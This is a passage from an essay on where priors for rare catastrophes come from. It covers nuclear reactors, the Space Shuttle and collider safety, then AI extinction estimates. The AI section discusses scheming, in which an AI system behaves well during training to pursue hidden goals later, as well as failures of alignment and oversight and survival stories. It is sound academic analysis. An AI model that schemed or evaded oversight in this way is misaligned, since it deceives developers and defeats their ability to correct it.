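The record shows that past reactors were far less safe than the EPR is supposed to be. It can't directly show how safe the EPR is, but the manufacturers have no operating record to support their figures either, and a short one would not help much. Rasmussen's team called it "significant" that some 200 reactor-years had passed without a fuel-melting accident. Even if such accidents happened once every 1,000 reactor-years on average, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none in 200.

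Reactors share many kinds of pumps, valves and operating procedures, so the nuclear experts mentioned in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) go too far when they consider every reactor too individual for anyone to assign a risk to a particular plant. Grouping facilities into a broad class can also mislead. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), compared the predictions of Rasmussen's team and others with 99 events from 1952 to 2009, but these events occurred in several kinds of nuclear facility.

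Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, chose a narrower class, mainly second-generation Western reactors, and used precursors, events that might have developed into core damage. Precursors provide more data because there are many more of them than accidents, but the analyst needs another causal model to estimate how often a precursor would become an accident. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* also treats severe accidents as incidents that escalated, and takes its priors for the failure rates from engineering judgement about core melts.

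Raju also argues that reactor suppliers' refusal to accept liability for accidents in India shows that they don't believe their own figures. If the risk were one in 10 million per year, as Indian officials claimed for one plant, insurance for the maximum legal liability of 25 billion rupees should cost only about 2,500 rupees a year. The refusal is some evidence that suppliers doubt the figures, but like other refusals to bet, it doesn't show what probability they assign to an accident. They may have feared that a future government would ignore the legal maximum, a possibility Raju raises.

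### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel booster rockets of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, and the vehicle broke up soon after launch. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 per flight, given by working engineers, to one in 100,000, given by management. Feynman pointed out that, at a risk of one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

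Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 more reasonable for mature designs, since many of the failures happened on a rocket's first few flights. With special care, engineers might achieve a figure below one in 100, but probably not one in 1,000. These figures were for a single rocket, and the Shuttle had two boosters, so the chance of a booster failure on each flight was about twice as high.

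NASA officials denied that the Shuttle belonged to this reference class, because the earlier rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success for a vehicle with a crew was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that human space flight relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. A crew gives engineers a reason to take more care, but does not make their rocket reliable. Feynman also noticed that the officials themselves appealed to history when they cited their "high degree of mission success". He asked why the engineers' judgement differed so much from the officials' if the officials were replacing statistics with engineering judgement.

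Before *Challenger*, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The probability of this record was about 79% if the risk per flight was one in 100, and almost 100% if it was one in 100,000, so the record was hardly any help in choosing between the two estimates. The condition of the boosters was more informative. On several flights, hot gas had partly eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, although the designers had intended no erosion. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the O-ring's radius. Because an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to the full radius, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there is no safety factor. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could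 rule out erosion three times as deep on a later flight.

NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to data without an understanding of the causes. Actual erosion could be twice what the curve predicted. A model of this kind does not justify a prior for conditions the data did not cover.

Estimates for the Shuttle's main engines varied just as widely:

| Source | Estimated risk of failure |
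|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made a rough estimate from test data. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half of that period and three times in the second. Engineers had apparently solved many of the problems, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this comes to one surprise in 500 engine-missions. The method was crude, but it allowed for failure paths that nobody had listed by using the rate at which such paths had appeared. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, by contrast, never has any recorded failures.

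NASA eventually flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. Suppose that every flight had the same risk p and that the flights were independent. The probability of two or more losses is

1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135 × p × (1 − p)¹³⁴

This probability is about one in a million if p is one in 100,000, and 39% if p is one in 100. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times more probable under the engineers' figure than under management's. Someone who had been 99.9% confident in management's figure and 0.1% confident in the engineers' should now be less than 0.4% confident in management's.

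This comparison slightly favors the engineers, because Feynman reported their estimate after the first loss. The 110 flights after *Challenger* are a fairer test. The probability of at least one loss in those flights was about 67% on the engineers' estimate and 0.1% on management's. The engineers' estimate still fits the record far better, but the record is too short to show how accurate it was. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk per flight between about one in 550 and one in 19. The risk also changed over time, because NASA redesigned the booster joints after 1986.

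The record of earlier rockets was a useful but somewhat pessimistic guide. With two boosters per flight, a failure rate of one in 50 per booster implies about five booster losses in 135 flights, and a rate of one in 100 implies about three. Only one of the Shuttle's two losses began with a booster. *Columbia* was lost after insulating foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. Even so, the failure rate of uncrewed rockets was a much better prior than the claim that a vehicle with people on board must be reliable.

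### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

In 1999, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory were preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide heavy nuclei at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this possibility but mentioned that the collisions might produce strangelets, hypothetical particles of a new kind of matter.

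*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Glashow and Wilson, who said a disaster would require strangelets to exist, form reasonably stable lumps, be negatively charged, and be light enough for RHIC to create. The physicists considered the first condition conceivable and the others unlikely. If all four held, a strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei, which are positively charged, and convert them into more strange matter in a chain reaction.

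RHIC had not yet produced any collisions, so the safety reviewers used evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have struck the Moon and other bodies for billions of years.

The rule that gave an upper limit of 3/1000 for a machine with 1,000 successful runs also applies to natural collisions. After N natural collisions without a disaster, the limit is 3/N for each collision, so a collider that produces n collisions has a total risk of at most 3n/N. If there were a billion times as many natural collisions as artificial ones, the limit would be three in a billion.

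The limit is valid only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters. A cosmic ray strikes the Moon at enormous speed, so any strangelet it created would also move fast and might break up before it came to rest. In RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. Collisions between cosmic rays in space offer a better comparison in this respect, because they can also produce slow particles. But a strangelet from such a collision would have to remain stable long enough to reach a star before it could cause any destruction that astronomers would notice.

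Reviewers of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, faced a similar problem with black holes. A neutral black hole created by a cosmic ray might fly through the Earth, while one created by the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside it. The reviewers therefore also cited the long survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such a black hole.

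In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent examined the two safety papers about RHIC, one by a panel for Brookhaven and the other by physicists at CERN. He argues that their numerical limits depend on assumptions about which collisions produce strangelets and about the strangelets' speed, stability and interactions with nuclei. If so, the limits can't be more certain than these assumptions.

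Kent also criticises the CERN physicists' claim that their limit made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. Kent says that a limit 100 million times higher would be consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth within five years, which implies that the original limit was about one in 100 million for five years. But 500 million years contain 100 million such periods, so a risk of that size would give a probability of disaster of about 63% over the whole time. The physicists mistook the time after which their limit no longer rules out a probable catastrophe for a time during which the collider is safe. Even a risk of one in 100 million is not obviously acceptable, because with six billion people alive in 1999, it means an expected loss of 60 lives, without counting future generations.

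In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent adds that ordinary scientific standards are too lax for such questions, since even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the error could hide a global catastrophe. He recommends that one group make the case for safety while another looks for flaws in it. Most discussions treat positively charged strangelets as harmless because they repel nuclei, but Kent's own search for flaws found that they might be dangerous if they somehow reached the Sun or an artificial fusion reaction. He considers this risk small and aims to test the safety argument, not to show that the risk is too high.

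*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, states that both RHIC papers contained serious conceptual errors that made the risk look smaller, and that the press had lost interest by the time the errors became known. Such errors don't make the disaster likely. The case for safety rests partly on the Moon's survival and partly on theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist. However, the two arguments are not fully independent, since both rely on what physicists believe about the stability and charge of strangelets.

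Both colliders have since run for years without a disaster, but this is only weak evidence for the reviewers' reassurances over Kent's objections. Even if the risk had been one in 1,000 per year, the chance of ten years without a disaster would have been 99%.

### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Predicted | Observed | Observed divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt, 1975 study | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 8 in 15,247 | about 10 |
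| Shuttle loss, management | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 | about 1,500 |
| Shuttle loss, engineers | 1 in 100 flights | 2 in 135 | about 1.5 |
| Collider disaster, CERN physicists | at most about 1 in 100 million in five years | none | cannot be calculated |

The engineers' estimate for the Shuttle fell well short of the five conditions for a justified prior, yet it was close to the Shuttle's actual record. It was a round number based on experience with rockets and visible problems with the hardware. Rasmussen's team had a far more detailed causal model, but their figure was about ten times too low for the world's reactors. The comparison doesn't show that rough judgement is better than fault trees, because reactor accidents are much rarer than rocket failures, and a missing failure path matters more when the calculated risk is very small.

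An incomplete list of failure paths is a bigger problem for reactors and the Shuttle than for colliders. If natural collisions are like those in a collider, the Moon's survival is evidence against every kind of disaster they could cause, including kinds nobody has imagined. But physicists still need a complete list of possible disasters, because they have to consider each kind in detail to decide whether the collisions are alike, as the problem of slow strangelets shows.

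Dependence between failures, through a common cause such as the tsunami or a design fault shared by every booster joint, makes low estimates for reactors and the Shuttle unreliable. For colliders, dependence helps the safety argument, because every collision obeys the same laws. If strangelets are dangerous, the danger would appear in natural collisions as well as artificial ones.

These three cases are famous partly because something went wrong or because people disagreed. In a similar example from Raju, Boeing estimated that the batteries of its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, and it happened twice in the first 52,000. An estimate that turns out to be about right seldom leads to an inquiry, so anyone who collects well-known failures will find that the estimates were usually too low. Finding out how reliable such estimates normally are would require choosing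 a sample of them before learning the outcomes.

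## Where the priors in estimates of AI catastrophe come from

Unlike reactors and the Space Shuttle, AI has no record of the kind of disaster people fear from it, so anyone who estimates the probability of one has to find a prior elsewhere. Some people look for similar past events. Others multiply the probabilities that successive safeguards fail, count the goals an AI system might have, or rely on forecasters with good track records. Norton would ask which fact about AI justifies using any of these methods.

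### Looking for similar cases

In 2023, Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes, the prior for human extinction from AGI by 2070 was anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in six. His averages for the separate classes over fifty years differ even more:

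| Reference class | What he estimated | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

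The average for species is more than 1,200 times the average for asteroids and similar threats. The choice between them depends on whether AGI is more like a new species or an asteroid. Freitas-Groff gives reasons on both sides. Asteroids have no goals, so AGI is probably more dangerous than they are, but the danger from AGI is more speculative. Most arguments that superhuman AI would be dangerous also apply to clever animals, but animals may die out from causes that have nothing to do with AGI.

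Ullian had a good reason to apply the failure rate of earlier solid-fuel rockets to the Shuttle's boosters, because the boosters could fail in some of the same ways. For AGI, the best candidate for such a reason is that more capable agents generally take resources that others need. If this were well established for agents of every kind, it would support using the record of species for AGI. But the evidence for it comes from animals, which did not design, train or test their competitors as people do with AI systems.

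The figure for inventions depends heavily on the prior Freitas-Groff chooses. No invention has caused human extinction, so he uses the Jeffreys prior, which gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless inventions. His lowest and highest figures, 0.61% and 6.33%, correspond to about 81 and about seven inventions. The gap can be this large because he counts both single inventions and whole categories of them. With 81 inventions, a uniform prior would double the lower figure to 1.2%. The prior concentrated near zero, from the example of the machine with 1,000 successful runs, would reduce it to about one in 80,000.

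In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no reference class. They contrast it with asteroid impacts, whose risk people can estimate although no large one has occurred in recorded history. People have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones from the relation between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests also help people estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

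Freitas-Groff tried a similar extrapolation, from serious incidents with existing AI systems to one that kills everybody, but he warns that the fit is poor. The asteroid extrapolation has what Norton calls a warranting fact, which is that large and small asteroids obey the same physics. Nobody has shown that an accident with a chatbot or a self-driving car is a small version of the process that would lead to extinction.

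Freitas-Groff answers the general objection by appealing to research on forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo found that forecasts are more likely to be realistic when they start from similar past cases (the "outside view") than when they rely only on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasters, reports that the best ones usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. But these findings come from fields where suitable base rates exist, so they can't show that a suitable base rate exists for AGI.

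Critics also complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the reference class that favors its view. Freitas-Groff replies that we can at least see which class someone needs to reach a high or low number. That is useful to know, but it doesn't make any of the numbers a justified prior. He calls his work rough and recommends it only as a starting point.

### Chains of safeguards

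An engineer without a good reference class for a whole plant can still break the problem into parts. In 2025, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, tried this for AI. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** AI never becomes extremely powerful, because the science is too hard.
- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
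- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but people can reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if at least one of these succeeds. Writing T, C, A and O for the four, the probability of destruction is

P(not-T) × P(not-C | not-T) × P(not-A | not-T, not-C) × P(not-O | not-T, not-C, not-A)

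Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people. The middle columns give the probability that each safeguard succeeds if the earlier ones have failed:

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
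| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's final figure is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ only by a factor of nine on each safeguard. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and the figures cover the next few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction by 2070.

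The formula is a theorem of probability, so it holds however the safeguards depend on each other, but people may put the wrong numbers into it. Suppose someone thinks that each of the four safeguards, considered on its own, has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying these figures gives 6.25%, which is the probability of destruction only if the failures are independent. If the safeguards are subject to common-cause failure, as the two pumps were, so that either all four fail or none do, the probability is 50%.

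The failures of different safeguards are probably not fully independent. Cappelen and colleagues claim that each safeguard faces its own, structurally independent challenges, but they also admit that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. If powerful AI systems conflict with people over resources or control, it will be harder both to give the systems harmless goals and to oversee them. So someone who imagines alignment failing for this reason should be less confident in oversight than someone who considers oversight alone.

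The authors conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. They point out that anyone who puts the chance of a plateau at 80% or less must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of success to keep the total under 5%. The calculation is correct, and optimists must therefore say what they expect to provide the safety. Pessimists who put the total above 50% must likewise think that each of the four safeguards is more likely to fail than to succeed. If all four are equally likely to fail, each must have more than an 84% chance of failing.

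Their case against oversight relies partly on how long the risk lasts. They argue that new capabilities will sometimes outrun existing safety methods, and that even if each dangerous period is short, there will be many over thousands of years. With a steady risk of 0.1% a year, the probability of destruction within 3,000 years is about 95%. But if the yearly risk halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18%. To choose between these estimates, we would need to know whether the risk stays steady, and no one has records of that.

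### Grossi's criticism

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no information should put the risk higher than 6.25%. He divides methods of oversight into those that use aligned AI to supervise other AI and those that don't. If alignment has failed, no method that uses aligned AI can work. So if the two kinds of method are equally likely, oversight has only a 25% chance of success at that stage instead of 50%, and the probability of destruction becomes

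0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 9.4%

He then adds a third kind of oversight that works by banning research into powerful AI, so it must fail if the ban has failed. This raises the figure to about 10.4%.

Grossi is right that oversight may depend on alignment, but his figures come from the principle of indifference, which he concedes is controversial. They also depend on which methods are listed. If someone listed ten equally likely methods of oversight, only one of which used aligned AI, the probability of destruction would be 6.9%. Since Cappelen and colleagues had already defined each 50% as conditional on the earlier failures, his argument is a reason to choose a different number for oversight, but it doesn't show a mistake in their formula.

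He also points out that trying one safeguard can weaken another. Suppose an accident leads governments to try to ban powerful AI, research loses its funding, and somebody builds it anyway. People would then know less about how to control it than if governments had never tried to ban it. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents reduced investment and may have delayed safer reactors. The chance that oversight fails after a failed ban therefore depends on how the ban failed, which a single number doesn't show.

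His most serious objection is that there may be survival stories nobody has thought of. If we add one catch-all story with a 50% chance of success, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to about 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four stories, each with a 50% chance, the figure falls to about 0.4%. Grossi concludes that neither a specific number nor a range has a sensible basis. Kaplan and Garrick had the same difficulty with their category of "other" reactor accidents, but there the unknown items raised the risk.

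That conclusion goes too far. Destruction requires the four known safeguards and all the unknown ones to fail, so it can't be more probable than the failure of the four alone. If 6.25% is the right figure for the four, the risk is between zero and 6.25%. The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this point in his own commentary, arguing that survival stories give an upper limit on the risk because people will overlook some of them, while stories about how AI could destroy humanity give a lower limit for the same reason. He recommends using both methods and concluding that at least one estimate is wrong if the lower limit exceeds the upper one.

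In Dung's example of a neglected survival story, there are many superhuman AI systems, none of them friendly to people, and each prevents the others from taking control. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper limit, but they doubt that the limit is much too high. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons she might stay away, such as illness or the lack of a babysitter. She could stay away for a reason not on the list, but that would be surprising.

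It would be surprising because we have been to many parties and know why people miss them. Nobody has that kind of experience with extremely powerful AI. Dung's limits also hold only if the numbers behind them are right, so if the four conditional probabilities are guesses, the upper limit is a guess too.

The chain does badly on the five conditions for a justified prior. None of the safeguards has a record against extremely powerful AI, nobody knows how strongly their failures depend on each other, and reasonable changes to the inputs move the answer from one in 10,000 to two in three. The chain still helps show where two people disagree. The alignment fan and the cultural plateau fan could see from the table that they differ most over alignment and oversight, and then look for evidence about those.

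### Counting possible goals

Some people try to estimate the probability that a powerful AI system will be aligned by considering all the goals it might have. They argue that most of these goals would be bad for people, so the system will probably have a harmful goal unless somebody manages to select a harmless one.

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument in a report on "scheming", in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. On this argument, a non-schemer must have fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can do well with almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so we should expect training to produce one.

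Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by constructing a parallel one with a false conclusion. A neural network that learns a general rule must behave in a specific way on new problems, while one that has only memorised its training examples can respond to new problems in any way. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to learn a general rule, and the parallel argument concludes that networks should almost never learn general rules.

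In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two numbers below 10,000. The number of ways to answer all 992 correctly and the rest arbitrarily has about 430 million digits, and only a tiny fraction of these ways give correct answers to even half of the other sums. Yet networks trained on this task learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

Networks can fit their training data and still do badly on new examples. Tom Goldstein and his colleagues deliberately trained some that scored nearly perfectly on their training data and little better than chance on new examples, while an ordinary network of the same kind got 98.5% of the new examples right. The bad networks often had internal settings similar to those of the good ones, but ordinary training didn't produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that training does not select at random from everything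 that fits the data, so we can't predict its result by counting the possibilities.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict version of the argument and gives more weight to a "hazy" one. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that the hazy version would also have given substantial weight to memorising.

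A defender can accept that. Before anyone had trained large networks, it was reasonable to think they might memorise, and many researchers did. Experiments then showed that they usually don't. Good results on new test problems are evidence that a network hasn't only memorised its examples, but they are little or no evidence against scheming, because a schemer would also do well to avoid suspicion. They would be evidence against scheming if whatever makes training favour general rules also made it disfavour schemers, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support.

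Other defenders object that the parallel argument relies on counting patterns of behaviour, when we should count the internal settings that training adjusts. A simple rule may correspond to many more settings than a complicated one. Computer programs have this property. One can pad a 100-bit program to 1,000 bits in 2⁹⁰⁰ ways, while a 1,000-bit table of answers leaves no room for padding. If we count 1,000-bit programs instead of behaviours, far more of them implement the simple rule than the table, which fits the experiments.

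This makes counting usable again, but only by adding an assumption about how training weighs the possibilities. It also leaves open whether a schemer is simpler than a system with the goals its developers wanted. Belrose and Pope think that scheming would require complicated reasoning and sudden changes of behaviour in response to subtle cues, and that networks tend towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. Their opponents think that a schemer could have a very simple goal.

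Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right thing to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. If training put a goal in a separate part of an AI system, and that goal determined everything the system did, one could at least argue for counting goals. But developers usually get better results by training a whole network for its task than by assembling it from separate parts. If "goal" is only our description of how a system tends to behave, the goal doesn't explain the behavior, and Huemer's proposal gives no reason to spread probability evenly over goals.

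Critics have compared these priors to Bertrand's paradox about random chords, since the answer may also depend on whether one counts goals, behaviours, programs or internal settings. Defenders reply that the choice hardly matters, because almost any method of drawing an AI system at random would give harmless goals a tiny probability unless it was designed to favour them.

The reply is plausible, but its claim about "almost any" method also relies on counting, in this case counting methods, so it is open to the same objection. More importantly, AI developers build in preferences by choosing the training data, rewarding some behaviour and penalising the rest. Evolution shows how much selection can achieve. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, yet animals with legs are common because legs are useful.

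Suppose there are a million harmful goals for every harmless one. If training is a thousand times more likely to produce any given harmless goal than any given harmful one, the resulting system has about a 0.1% chance of being harmless. If training favours each harmless goal by a factor of ten million, the chance is about 91%. Counting goals gives us at most the million-to-one ratio, but the fact that would warrant a prior is how strongly training favours each harmless goal.

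So counting arguments support the weaker claim that harmless goals won't arise by luck and some process has to select for them. People on both sides could accept this and still disagree about how well training selects for such goals.

### What a forecaster's record shows

A forecaster can offer a prior without any model or reference class and ask people to trust it because of earlier successes. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament, lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results:

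| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

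If a good record on short-range questions is a warranting fact, it favours the superforecasters' lower figures. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer those figures to the experts', because research has found that training in forecasting often matters more than expertise in the subject. But they don't think anyone should trust either set of numbers. Someone who has called many elections correctly gains no authority to predict that aliens will land next year, because the skill may not carry over to such a different question.

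The superforecasters' record is good evidence for their predictions about future elections, since the same things decide one election after another and forecasters quickly find out when they are wrong. It is weaker evidence for their views on AI. It could support an estimate of how soon AI will pass a certain test, if they have already predicted similar tests well. Such a record would help assess the survival story in which AI reaches a technical plateau. It would help much less with the stories that depend on alignment or oversight, because nobody has yet been able to test predictions about how these work for extremely powerful systems.

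Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating small risks, whether from AI or anything else. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule.

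The figure of a trillion assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that most of the difference between their scores is due to luck. If both answered the *same* questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. By a rough calculation, about 80,000 questions would then be enough, and only about 800 of them would involve such events. The habit would be even easier to detect in someone who gave 1% to 500 separate one-in-a-million events. Almost certainly none of them would happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 0.7%.

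One could test people's skill with small probabilities by asking them about hundreds of unlikely events that will resolve soon. This would usefully show who routinely says 1% when they mean "almost never", but not whether they can recognise what makes extinction from AI likely or unlikely. That depends on different facts from those behind a rare earthquake or a surprising resignation.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI is extraordinarily powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, but they show only that a bias could exist and don't measure it.

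Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring rules is less convincing. They think proper rules give forecasters an incentive to exaggerate, because someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million does best by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but about 5,000 times the lower one. Lewis's principle recommends the same averaging for anyone unsure of a chance, like the person who weighed three hypotheses about a coin. If the result seems wrong for AI, the reason must be that the two candidate figures, or the equal weights on them, have no good basis.

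### Should governments use the numbers?

Being entitled to a personal credence doesn't necessarily entitle someone to impose its consequences on others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of AI risk as an academic exercise or as a help to private decision makers, but they object when governments use them to justify costly restrictions, for example on companies that want to release their AI models openly. A government owes people an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a good forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't one. They also think the numbers are misleading because experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which officials then turn back into vague fears.

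Advocates of forecasting answer that everyone in the debate is making forecasts anyway. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" is also making a claim about its probability, but one that nobody can check or compare. Stating a number makes disagreements visible. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a sign of how differently people interpret the same figure, since they would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower. But the example also supports the case for forecasting, because nobody would have noticed this difference if she had only called herself an optimist.

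Numbers also let people say in advance how evidence would change their views. One person might put the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and both could say how much a major cyberattack by AI would change their estimates. If one happens, others can check whether they update as they said they would. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers published confident predictions both that it would invade and that it wouldn't, while the combined estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before the invasion. Advocates of forecasting cite this as an unusual event for which a changing number was more informative than the commentary.

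That example shows that probabilities can be useful without a perfect reference class. But invasions are far more common than human extinctions, and the forecasters could watch troops gather at the border. The argument that numbers communicate clearly would also apply to a number with no evidence behind it. A government can learn from a figure of 10% exactly what the forecaster thinks, but it still has to ask what the forecaster's reasons are.

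The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain how they reached their figures, and they favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. They recommend policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible. A reader's comment on their essay reasonably asks why policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, they need some other support for this claim.

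Another reader points out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show. A forecaster who says 1% may be assuming that governments will act in time. If so, an official who does nothing because the estimate is low undermines the assumption behind it. With asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect them, and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies that make their systems more capable also try to make them do what users want, and it is hard to say what AI development without any safety work would look like.

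## Whether evidence can correct a prior about an unprecedented catastrophe

Many Bayesians would say it hardly matters where a prior about AI comes from, because enough evidence will overwhelm it. In 1963, Edwards, Lindman and Savage gave the way evidence brings differing opinions together as one reason people call empirical research objective.

Suppose two people give a hypothesis probabilities of 1% and 50%, and both see the same ten independent observations, each twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the first person's probability to about 91% and the second's to 99.9%. Someone who started at one in a million would reach only 0.1%, and would need about ten more such observations to pass 50%. But if every observation is equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and no one's probability changes,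 however many observations they make.

The prior still affects the result even when the evidence is good. Bayes' theorem multiplies both people's odds by the same number, so the second person's odds are always 99 times the first's. This makes little difference to their probabilities when both are nearly certain that the hypothesis is true. If the ten observations had pointed the other way, though, the two people would have ended with probabilities of about one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Those differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but a government that multiplied each by the loss from a catastrophe would get expected losses that differ about a hundredfold.

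### What the convergence theorems require

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem about merging opinions in 1962. It concerns two people who see the same growing body of evidence, which eventually settles every question that interests them. If the first person gives probability zero to everything that the second does, then the first gives probability 1 to their opinions becoming arbitrarily close.

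Nielsen and Stewart examine these conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Opinions of 99% and 1% satisfy the condition about zero probabilities, but opinions of one in a million and zero may not. They deny that rationality requires people to agree on which possibilities have probability zero. A rule against zero priors would not work in general because, as Lin points out, statisticians routinely use a uniform prior over a coin's possible biases, which gives each exact value probability zero.

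The requirement that evidence settle the question is harder to meet for human extinction, because nobody would be left to compare opinions afterwards. The theorem also doesn't determine how close two people's opinions will be before the decisive evidence arrives, and its guarantee holds only from each person's own point of view. Clark Glymour complained in 1980 that a related theorem, about Bayesians converging to the truth, shows only that they are certain they will converge.

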